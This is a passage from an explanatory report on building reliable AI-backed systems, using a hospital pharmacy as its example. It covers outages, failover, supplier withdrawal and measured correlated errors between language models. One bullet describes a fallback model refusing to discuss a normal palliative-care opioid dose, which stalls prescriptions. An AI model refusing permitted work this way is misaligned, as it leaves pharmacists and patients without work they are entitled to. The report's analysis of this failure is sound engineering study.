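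About 14% of that gateway's servers were already out of service, which raised the load on each of the others by about 16%. This caused no problems for hours, until North American traffic reached its daily peak and the load exposed a software defect that had been dormant since July. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their work to the remaining servers, which then failed too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive in less than two hours. If traffic had stayed constant, each surviving server would have faced five times its normal share.

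In its post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) said that the combination of reduced capacity, Teams traffic and peak load was within normal operating limits and would not have caused disruption without the defect. However different the two gateways were, they gave no protection here because both services relied on the same one by the afternoon. A test that moved Teams to that gateway at a quiet hour would have passed.

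Microsoft's Outlook outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as they came back. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to change how Teams traffic responds to failures and to divide the gateway's capacity into smaller zones.

The failure also affected rival AI assistants. ChatGPT and Claude can both use connectors, which let an assistant read a customer's mail, calendar and files. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI recorded elevated errors in its Microsoft 365 connector, and that Anthropic's mail, calendar and search tools returned errors for many requests. A company that switched from one assistant to the other would still have been unable to search its mail. Similarly, if the pharmacy's patient record system is down, neither model can retrieve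 a patient's allergies.

The hospital cannot stop other customers from crowding its second provider, but it can pay for reserved capacity, which the provider sets aside even when the hospital isn't using it. The hospital should size the reservation for its busiest hour. The pharmacy's 4,000 prescriptions a day average 167 an hour, but if half arrive between eight and noon, the second model needs to handle 500 an hour.

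The fallback's hourly limit also needs room for the backlog. Suppose the switch takes 30 minutes at the busiest time, leaving 250 prescriptions waiting. A limit of 500 an hour would only keep pace with new arrivals, so the queue would last until the peak ended. A limit of 600 would clear it in two and a half hours. The software should send urgent prescriptions first and space out its retries so that a recovering service does not receive the whole queue at once.

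Reserved capacity protects a customer against other customers' demand, but not against a fault in something they all share. During the OpenAI incident of 2 June, delays affected customers who paid for priority processing as well as those who paid by use, because the trouble arose before requests reached a model. A contract for "priority" also may not reserve any capacity.

### Why a model is harder to replace than a server

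When a database server fails and a replica takes over, the replica accepts the same commands and returns the same data. A backup language model isn't guaranteed to match the original this closely. McDonald argues in *LLM failover is not cloud failover* that the second model has to do the same job inside the same workflow, but can differ in its output format, tool use, response to errors, and decisions to proceed or refuse. The essay is based on practical experience, not measurements, but each difference is easy to imagine in the pharmacy.

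- **Output format.** The hospital's software expects a field that contains either "clear" or "hold". The second model writes "hold, pending kidney results", which the software cannot interpret. If the software treats everything except an exact "hold" as clear, it releases the prescription.
- **Tool calls.** The primary looks up the patient's weight before it judges a child's dose. With the same prompt, the second model skips the lookup and assumes a typical weight, or asks for it under a name that the record system does not recognise.
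- **Error handling.** The dose table fails to load. The primary reports the problem and holds the prescription, while the second model fills in a limit from memory.
- **Refusals.** The second model declines to discuss a high dose of an opioid, although the dose is normal in palliative care. Prescriptions pile up for the pharmacist just when the pharmacy is already short of help.

McDonald points out that giving both models the same reference documents reduces some wrong answers but does not make the models behave the same way. Retrying a request helps when the network is unreliable, but not when the model misunderstands its task. The hospital therefore needs a separate prompt for the second model, a check on the format of every answer, and a rule that any answer the software cannot interpret means "hold".

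These arrangements decay as models receive updates, staff revise the primary's prompt, and someone adds a field to the patient record. McDonald advises keeping the second path in regular use, because otherwise it will be broken on the day it is needed. The pharmacy could send 5% of its prescriptions, or 200 a day, to the second model all year. An expired key or a changed format would then show up within hours. If the second model garbled one answer in 500, the pharmacy would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one case within a week. The small daily share would be a poor test of capacity, however, because the second model would have to handle twenty times as much work during an outage.

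An alternative is a simpler fallback. McDonald suggests a smaller model, or even rules and templates, that does only the essential part of the job and passes uncertain cases to a person. In the pharmacy, a rule-based program could compare each dose with a fixed maximum and check recorded allergies, and pharmacists could review whatever it flagged. It would miss problems that the language model can find in a doctor's free-text notes, but the hospital could test it thoroughly, and it would behave the same way next year.

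Many organisations switch between models using a gateway, a program that receives every request and sends it to whichever model is available. With two providers behind it, the gateway can become the least reliable part of the design. A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year, as much as the pharmacy loses when its providers share 20% of their downtime. The hospital's software therefore needs a way to reach at least one provider without the gateway, using a separate key and address.

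A running gateway can still misclassify a failure. On 2 June, the service that counts requests for Codex became unhealthy, and OpenAI's systems rejected requests with code 429, which normally means that the customer has sent too many. Software that relies on this code will slow down and retry later instead of switching to another model, because the code indicates a problem with the customer's usage rather than the provider's service. A safer rule for the pharmacy would send new work to the second model whenever fewer than, say, nine in ten requests over the last five minutes have produced a usable answer within the time limit, regardless of the error codes.

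Buying from several suppliers does not guarantee that a product keeps working either. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, also had problems on 3 September. According to IBTimes Australia, Cursor blamed the Grok and Claude outages.

### The same model by another route

If the hospital only needs to survive an outage, it may not need a different model, because large developers often sell their models through other companies' clouds as well as directly. Claude reportedly had outages of its own on 12 and 13 November that did not affect customers who reached it through other clouds. If so, a second route to the same model would have been enough, and would have avoided most of the differences in format, tools and refusals that come with switching models. The hospital would still have to confirm that the other cloud runs the model on separate machines with a separate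 login, since a cloud that only forwards requests to the developer adds no protection.

| Cover for loss of service | Works when | Fails when | Effort to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same provider | Only the primary model is down | The provider, the account or its login is down | Moderate: new prompt and tests |
| The same model through another cloud | The developer's own service or the hospital's account there is down | The developer withdraws the model, or both routes use one data centre or network | Small: another login, and perhaps some missing features |
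| A model from another developer | The first developer is down or withdraws its model | Both depend on one supplier, or displaced users fill the second | Large |
| An open-weight model on the hospital's own machines | Any outside service is down | The hospital's own power, network or hardware fails | Large, plus equipment and upkeep |
| Rules and pharmacists | No model is available | The record system is down, or the work exceeds what staff can review | Small, if staff stay in practice |

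An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. The option in the second row will often be the best value for short outages, but it won't help if the developer decides to stop supplying the model. None of the options in the first three rows will help if the hospital's own internet link fails.

### When the supplier withdraws

A customer can usually wait out an outage, which ends when engineers repair the fault, but a withdrawal lasts until someone changes a decision or the customer finds a replacement. Availability figures usually leave out withdrawals, although they can cause far more downtime. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days after its launch in 2026. That is about 432 hours, nearly ten times the yearly downtime of a provider with 99.5% availability. The pharmacy would handle 72,000 prescriptions in that period. Even if it expected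 only one such event in ten years, it would lose about as many hours on average to withdrawals as to ordinary outages.

An earlier model from the same developer may be a sufficient fallback if the suspension applies only to the new one, so the hospital should keep the old model's prompt and tests working for some time after an upgrade. It should also wait before making a newly launched model its primary one.

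A provider can withdraw access to a model for reasons unrelated to the model's performance. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. The trigger was Cursor's change of ownership, which no test of either company's systems would have revealed. Cursor had alternatives because it already offered models from other developers. A product built around one developer's models would have had about eleven weeks to find a replacement.

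Model providers face the same risk from their own suppliers. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has described Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 as a 180-day arrangement that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. He added that SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes a further condition that lets SpaceX reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, and calls this a new form of supply chain risk. Anthropic has other suppliers, so a complete stop is unlikely, but a sudden loss of capacity could still lower usage limits. That would hurt a hospital that had counted on Claude to take over its full load.

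For each supplier, the hospital can compare the notice the contract guarantees with the time it needs to put a replacement into service. If it takes 16 weeks to choose a model, adapt the prompts, test them on past prescriptions and obtain approval, eleven weeks' notice leaves a gap of five weeks, or 140,000 prescriptions. Longer notice would close the gap, but a supplier may not be able to promise it when an authority orders the suspension. Approving the replacement in advance works with or without longer notice. The hospital would need a signed contract for a second developer's model that has already passed the hospital's tests and shares no owner or licence with the first.

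## Why separately built components fail on the same inputs

A second developer's model can keep the pharmacy running when the first developer's service is down, but it may get the same prescriptions wrong. Engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors in ordinary software through *N-version programming*, an idea from 1978. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. The method relies on separate teams making their mistakes on different inputs.

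### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the screening would not remove the same mistake from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the 241 values it produced for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

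Of the 27 versions, six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

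Some pairs failed together far more often than this tenfold excess suggests. One California version failed on only 0.09% of inputs overall, but it failed on all 323 inputs where one Virginia version failed. The same California version never failed together with another Virginia version, which had 53 failures.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. That oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. They had also asked the programmers which parts of the problem were hardest and got surprisingly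 similar answers.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the classroom programmers worked without proper development rules and tested too little. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams produced only one identical pair of faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

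In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' earlier studies (where the inputs may have been deliberately difficult). They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and only the failures affect a vote. The Los Angeles team had not published failure rates or tested for independence, and its 64-page specification had dictated many of the algorithms.

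The best evidence in the reply comes from NASA researchers who, working with one of the critics, collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities and also found that failures were not independent. The critics may still be right that stricter development reduces shared faults, but nobody in the dispute had tested this in a controlled comparison.

In Knight and Leveson's data, voting helped a great deal, cutting the average failure rate from 0.07% for one version to 0.004% for a vote of three. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.0001%, judging by the failure counts they published. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have expected roughly one-fortieth of the failures that actually occurred.

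### The Eckhardt-Lee model: some inputs are harder

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation that requires no contact between the teams. Suppose a version is picked at random from all those that competent teams might write from a specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that this version fails on x.

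Now pick two versions separately. On a given input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The designer, however, doesn't know which input will come next and has to average over all of them:

P(one version fails) = mean of θ

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, two versions picked this way will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams had no contact.

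Suppose that 90% of the pharmacy's prescriptions are easy, with a difficulty of 0.1%, and 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 10%. The mean is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

Independence predicts that both models fail on 1.09% of 1.09%, or 0.012%. The true figure is

0.9 × (0.1%)² + 0.1 × (10%)² = 0.100%

The two models fail together about eight times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If both models check all 4,000 prescriptions a day, they will both get the same four wrong each day, rather than one every two days. When the first model gets a prescription wrong, the second also gets it wrong 9.2% of the time, although it fails on only 1.09% of prescriptions overall. Nearly all the joint failures fall on the hardest tenth of prescriptions, so making both models better at easy ones would hardly change the joint failure rate.

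The same variation limits how much voting helps. With these numbers, a majority vote of three fails 0.28% of the time, compared with 0.035% if the versions failed independently. On any input with a difficulty above 50%, voting does harm, because most versions are wrong and outvote the ones that are right.

The model describes an average over possible pairs, which Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, distinguish from the reliability of one specific pair. The California version shows how large the difference can be, since its failures always coincided with one partner's and never with another's. A hospital buys one specific pair of models, so the theory gives the hospital reason not to assume independence but cannot supply that pair's conditional failure probability.

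### The Littlewood-Miller extension: a different kind of component

In the Eckhardt-Lee model, both versions come from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the second version to come from a different method of development, with its own difficulty for each input. With methods A and B,

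P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if A's hard inputs tend to be easy for B, in which case A and B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The table uses the earlier numbers, so 10% of prescriptions are hard for each component, and each fails on 1.09% of all prescriptions. Only the overlap between the two hard groups changes.

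| Share of A's hard prescriptions that are also hard for B | Both fail | Prescriptions that both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.100% | 4 a day |
| Half | 0.051% | 2 a day |
| One tenth | 0.012% | 1 every 2 days |
| None | 0.002% | 1 every 12 days |

With an overlap of one tenth, the result equals the figure for independent failures, because two unrelated groups of this size would overlap by that much by chance. The result is better than independence only if the second component fails less often on A's hard prescriptions than on the rest.

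A fallback that uses a different method from the main system is less likely to fail on the same inputs than one that only comes from a different maker. Two language models both have to interpret a doctor's note, so an ambiguous note is likely to be hard for both. A program that compares the dose field with a fixed maximum never reads the note, so an odd abbreviation there cannot affect its result. But if the patient's recorded weight is wrong, the model and the program can both clear an overdose, and catching it takes a person or system with another source for the weight.

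A different kind of component can be useful even if it is less accurate. Suppose the rule-based program finds 30% of prescriptions hard, none of which are hard for the model. The program then fails on 3.07% of prescriptions, almost three times as many as the model. But both fail on only 0.004% of prescriptions, a twenty-fifth of the figure for two models that find the same prescriptions hard. This benefit requires both components to be running, with either able to hold a prescription. During an outage the program works alone, and the failure rate is 3.07%.

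The formula does not show which methods have different hard inputs, so someone must measure how often the methods fail together. This is impractical when joint failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require. The pharmacy's target is easier, but to show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below 0.002%, it would still need about 150,000 prescriptions with no joint failures. That would take more than five weeks, and a pharmacist would have to establish the right answer for every prescription.

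### Repeats with language models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents that write and test programs. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests and was then tested on a million random inputs.

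More than half of these programs (27) never failed. At least two of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap, because pairs that include one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, account for nearly three quarters of the expected figure. Each language had 419 joint failures, compared with an expected 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Shape of Code calculates somewhat higher expected values, but the excess remains large.

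Most of the failures came from the specification's test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much bigger than the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 52 pairs of failing programs from the same agent system, 34 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems. Changing the supplier therefore lowered the share of exact matches only from 65% to 55%.

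Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because having programs vote in groups of three cut average failures per million from 387 to 131. The very poor program explains much of that gain. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173. Voting easily corrects for one bad program, but not for a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst trios still failed 419 times. The experiment also covers only one problem, whose specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it in training.

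*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five programming languages, and includes only programs that passed three basic tests. The average program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of those expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the voting programs came from one model, the gains fell to 27% and 24% of those expected.

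The same study supports the idea that difficult inputs cause shared failures. The score for overlapping failures, which is zero if failures are independent, was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases such as the largest permitted values. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure could come from the same mistake. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most contained the same reasoning error.

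The best pair of models reached 97%, but the stronger of the two reached 98% alone. A hospital should therefore compare any proposed vote with its best single model before paying for the others. The study did not include the largest current models, which may make fewer errors, but that would not by itself make their remaining errors independent.

### The Six Sigma Agent

Some designs for AI systems still assume that components fail independently. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) split a task into small steps and have several models vote on each. They report that thirteen agents, each wrong 5% of the time, reach the manufacturing standard of 3.4 failures per million steps. They also claim that eleven agents can meet this target even if their errors have a correlation of up to about 0.99. This cannot be right, because at a correlation of 1 all eleven would be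 wrong together and the vote would fail 5% of the time, and at 0.99 it would fail almost as often.

Their own equation shows the problem. They treat the agents as failing all together in a share ρ of cases and independently in the rest. If p is the error rate of one agent and P_ind is the failure rate of an independent vote, then

P(vote fails) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρ × p

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the last term alone is 0.5%, or 5,000 failures per million, almost 1,500 times the target. Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families, which gives at least 0.4%.

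The figure of 0.99 comes from an algebra error. If T is the target, the largest correlation that meets it is (T − P_ind) / (p − P_ind). Patel and colleagues used p − T as the numerator, which gives the share of cases in which the agents must be independent. With the correct formula, thirteen agents can have a correlation of at most about 0.00005. Eleven agents would miss the target even with no correlation, because they would fail 5.8 times per million. Another theorem in the same paper accordingly requires thirteen.

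The reported reliability is not independent evidence either, because an appendix to the January 2026 version derives the failure rates from the binomial formula, which assumes independent errors. For thirteen agents, that formula gives about 1 failure per million, not 3.4. The published voting procedure also stops once 60% of the agents agree, so three matching wrong answers out of five would decide the result before any more agents voted. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share.

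Their equation may overestimate how often a vote of real models fails, because it assumes that correlated models fail all together or not at all. The pharmacy's easy and hard prescriptions in the Eckhardt-Lee example also produce a correlation of about 0.08 between two models. A vote of thirteen such models would fail about 10 times per million, because each model still gets 90% of the hard prescriptions right. The equation would give about 890. The correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a large vote fails, so a designer also needs to know how often most of the models are wrong at once.

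## Measuring how often two models fail together

Two models may share mistakes because some inputs are hard for both, but you have to measure how many a particular pair shares. Suppose the hospital tests its primary model and a possible second model on 1,000 past prescriptions. For each prescription, each model chooses one of four dose bands for the patient, and a pharmacist determines which band is correct.

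| | Second model right | Second model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Primary wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Each model is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second model would also be wrong on about 5% of the 50 prescriptions the primary gets wrong, which is two or three. It is actually wrong on 20 of them, so its conditional failure probability is 40%.

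A fallback needs this probability to be low. If a monitor rejects a wrong answer from the primary model and the software then asks the second model, the second model's answer will also be wrong about four times in ten.

In a cross-check, both models answer every prescription, and the software calls a pharmacist when the answers differ. An error gets through only if both models choose the same wrong band. Suppose they do so on 12 of the 20 prescriptions that both get wrong. Then

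P(same wrong answer) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong given A wrong) × P(same answer given both wrong)

1.2% = 5% × 40% × 60%

The cross-check therefore misses 12 of the primary's 50 errors. If the models could answer only "clear" or "hold", it would miss all 20 cases where both are wrong, because their wrong answers would always match. Asking for more detailed answers makes a cross-check more sensitive, but it also produces more disagreements that don't matter.

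Most published figures concern cross-checks, because researchers usually count how often wrong answers match. Such figures are not conditional failure probabilities.

### How often wrong answers match

The 60% agreement that Gradient Institute cites comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the other (Helm) by Stanford University. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They then used a regression to estimate how much a shared developer, a shared base architecture and higher accuracy each add to that agreement.

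| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Average agreement when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Added if both come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

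Models that share a company or an architecture make matching errors measurably more often, but the increase is small compared with the agreement between unrelated models. On Helm, accuracy has about six times as much effect as the company. A hospital that buys the two best models from different companies may therefore get more matching errors than one that buys two mediocre models from the same company.

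Some pairs of models are far more alike than their names suggest. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

The comparison with random answers exaggerates the effect somewhat. If one wrong option is especially plausible, two models can both choose it without having anything in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that more accurate models may choose these more often, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

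Their averages also give a rough conditional failure probability. Two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies give matching answers on 69% of all questions, on 24% of the questions that at least one gets wrong, and on 60% of the questions that both get wrong. When at least one model is wrong, their answers can match only if both are wrong, so both are wrong on 40% of those questions (24% ÷ 60%). Their answers differ on 31% of all questions, which is 76% of the questions that at least one gets wrong. At least one model is therefore wrong on 41% of all questions (31% ÷ 76%), and both are wrong on 16% (40% of 41%). Each model is then wrong on about 29% of all questions, and the second is wrong on about 57% of the questions the first gets wrong, twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

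### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Independent models that are each right 90% of the time give the same correct answer on 81% of questions. A measure of similarity has to subtract this expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models are with chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. Unlike error consistency, an older measure of this kind, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, because a model that is 51% sure of an answer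 and one that is 49% sure of it are nearly identical, even if their final choices differ.

The hospital can calculate a simple version without the probabilities. Its two models agree on 932 of the 1,000 prescriptions, or 93.2%. Independent models would agree on 90.3%, assuming that two wrong answers match one time in three. The hospital's models exceed that by 2.9 percentage points out of a possible 9.7, which gives a similarity of 0.30. The second model is also wrong on 40% of the prescriptions the primary gets wrong, so a similarity of 0.30 does not mean that the models share 30% of their errors.

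Goel and colleagues report that popular frontier models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which agrees with the effect of accuracy that Kim and colleagues found. Upgrading both models could therefore reduce the hospital's errors while raising the share of the remaining errors that the models have in common. The joint error rate could still fall, so the hospital should measure it again after an upgrade.

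### Predicting shared errors from ordinary text

A pharmacist has to label cases before the hospital can measure how often two models fail together, so a way to screen candidates that takes less work would be useful. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou try a method that needs only ordinary text from each model.

Their method relies on file compression. A compression program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take less space together than separately. The compression distance is

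distance = (size of both together − size of the smaller) / size of the larger

where every size is measured after compression. If two texts shrink to 600 bytes each and to 900 bytes together, the distance is 0.5. If they need 1,200 bytes together, they share no patterns that the program can use, and the distance is 1.

Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models. The raw distance between models' answers partly reflects which characters each model uses, so they also measured the distance on scrambled copies of the answers. They kept only the part of the raw distance that the scrambled distance could not predict, which depends on the order of the text.

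The same models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, attempting each question five times. For every pair of models, the researchers took the combinations of attempts in which at least one model was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They estimated how often a pair would agree by chance from the wrong answers of the other 36 models, which accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

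The chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. For models like the hospital's, which are wrong 5% of the time and choose the same wrong band in 60% of shared errors, this corresponds to a drop from about 46% to about 29% in the probability that one fails when the other does. Even 29% is nearly six times the 5% expected if the models failed independently.

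The distance is a weak guide to how often any single pair will fail together. After Tieman and Markou allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, its rank correlation with shared failure was −0.216, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the uncertainty interval excluded zero on only four. The result also depends on the correction for scrambled text, because with the raw distance, more distant pairs share slightly more errors. The researchers did not test whether choosing distant models makes a combined system more reliable. The hospital could use the distance to decide which pairs to test first, but not to approve a pair.

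Similarity of meaning did not help predict shared failure either. Shared failure was 0.141 among the pairs of models whose answers were most similar in meaning and 0.139 among the pairs whose answers differed most, so two models that sound different in conversation may still make the same mistakes.

The table applies the different measures to the hospital's 1,000 prescriptions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
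|---|---|---|
| Conditional failure probability | Both wrong, out of the primary's errors | 20 / 50 = 40% |
| Errors that a cross-check misses | Same wrong answer, out of all cases | 12 / 1,000 = 1.2% |
| Agreement when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | Same wrong answer, out of cases both get wrong | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| Agreement when at least one is wrong (Tieman and Markou, before the chance correction) | Same wrong answer, out of cases at least one gets wrong | 12 / 80 = 15% |
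| Similarity (Goel and colleagues, without probabilities) | Agreement beyond that of independent models | 0.30 |

All five results describe the same pair of models, so a designer comparing figures from two papers first needs to check that they measure the same thing.

### Copies of one model, and mixtures

In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured joint failure directly, using models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give one another hints about them. Each player followed one of two conventions for hints, and the models had to work out which one from a transcript of the first two rounds. Because there were only two possible answers, models that were both wrong always agreed, so comparing their answers would miss every joint error.

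The researchers sampled each model four times on each of 250 games. The table covers players who had received a hint, which gave the models some evidence.

| Three readers | One reader wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9.0% | 0.15% |
| Three different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

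Opus 5.5 makes about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of Opus 5.5 are all wrong more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini, because the Opus 5.5 copies mostly make the same errors. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, the other three also did so 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Beaumaster and Schrater calculate that three copies of Opus 5.5 are equivalent to only 1.11 independent readers.

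Mixing models helped a little. Three different Claude models were individually less accurate than Opus 5.5, yet all three were wrong at once less often than three copies of Opus 5.5 were. The mixed models still failed together about fourteen times as often as independent readers would. The researchers estimate that differences in difficulty between players would alone make copies fail together 4 to 11 times as often as independence predicts. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as difficulty could explain. Mixing models removed this excess but not the effect of difficulty.

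The prompt was another source of shared errors. When a player had received no hint, most samples chose the convention the prompt listed first. If the hospital gives both models the same list of dose bands in the same order, it may create a similar shared default. Varying the order might remove that default, but copies with different prompts still did worse in the game than copies with independent errors would have. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) but was no more accurate on players who had received a hint.

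People share errors too. In existing data on photograph labelling, three labellers were all wrong 39 times as often as independent labellers of the same accuracy would have been. The figure was 2.7 times both for judging emotions in video clips and for forecasting world events.

These multiples come from one game and essentially one prompt, so they may not carry over to prescriptions. Beaumaster and Schrater point out that the apparent size of the excess also depends on what a researcher assumes about chance. The conditional failure probability needs no such assumption. If both models clear an overdose, the patient suffers the same harm whether the cause was shared training or an illegible note.

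### Does the model family matter?

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. They measured the size of each error, in powers of ten, and its direction, not just whether the answer was wrong.

Copies of a model tended to miss the same question by the same amount. For the median model, this shared error made up 91% of the variation. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by only 1.7%. Averaging thirty independent answers that were unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

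All 15 models also tended to err in the same direction, overestimating quantities below a million and underestimating those above a billion. If the pharmacy's two models both set the limit too high for small children, the average of their limits will also be too high.

Letting the copies discuss their answers made them agree without making them much more accurate. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the copies' shared error had hardly changed. A cross-check should therefore compare the answers each model gives before seeing the other's.

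The result for model families seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. The average errors of two models from the same family had a correlation of 0.833, compared with 0.825 for models from different families, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Models of the same generation had a correlation of 0.871, compared with 0.824 for other pairs (p = 0.02). This may be a real effect, but it comes from one of many exploratory tests, and the researchers did not correct for how many they ran.

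The two studies differ in ways that probably explain most of the conflict:

- **Number of pairs.** Fortuna and Bertalanič had 105 pairs of models, while Kim and colleagues had 60,726 on the Hugging Face leaderboard alone. An effect of a few points is easy to miss among 105 pairs. In a smaller test by Kim and colleagues, in which models rated job applicants, there were 190 pairs and the company effect was also too small to distinguish from zero.
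- **Closeness of the relatives.** The Hugging Face leaderboard includes many models that people made by retraining someone else's model, so some pairs began as the same model. The Fermi families consist mainly of models of different sizes or generations.
- **Type of answer.** Two models either choose the same wrong option or they don't, whereas a correlation also reflects the size of each error. A few questions with enormous errors can push the correlation up for every pair, which leaves less room for a family effect. Methods that limit their influence reduced the average correlation between models from 0.83 to about 0.65.

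Both studies found that models from different families share many errors, so a difference in family is weak evidence that two models fail independently. The clearest warning sign of shared errors is a common base model.

As with the voting programs, the best single model was hard to beat. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Mixing five models of similar accuracy did reduce the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies. They used small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the results may differ for larger models.

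### Measuring the hospital's own pair

To fill in the two-by-two table, the hospital needs a sample of its own prescriptions and a reliable answer for each.

1. Draw the prescriptions at random from recent work.
2. Have a pharmacist decide the right answer without seeing what either model said.
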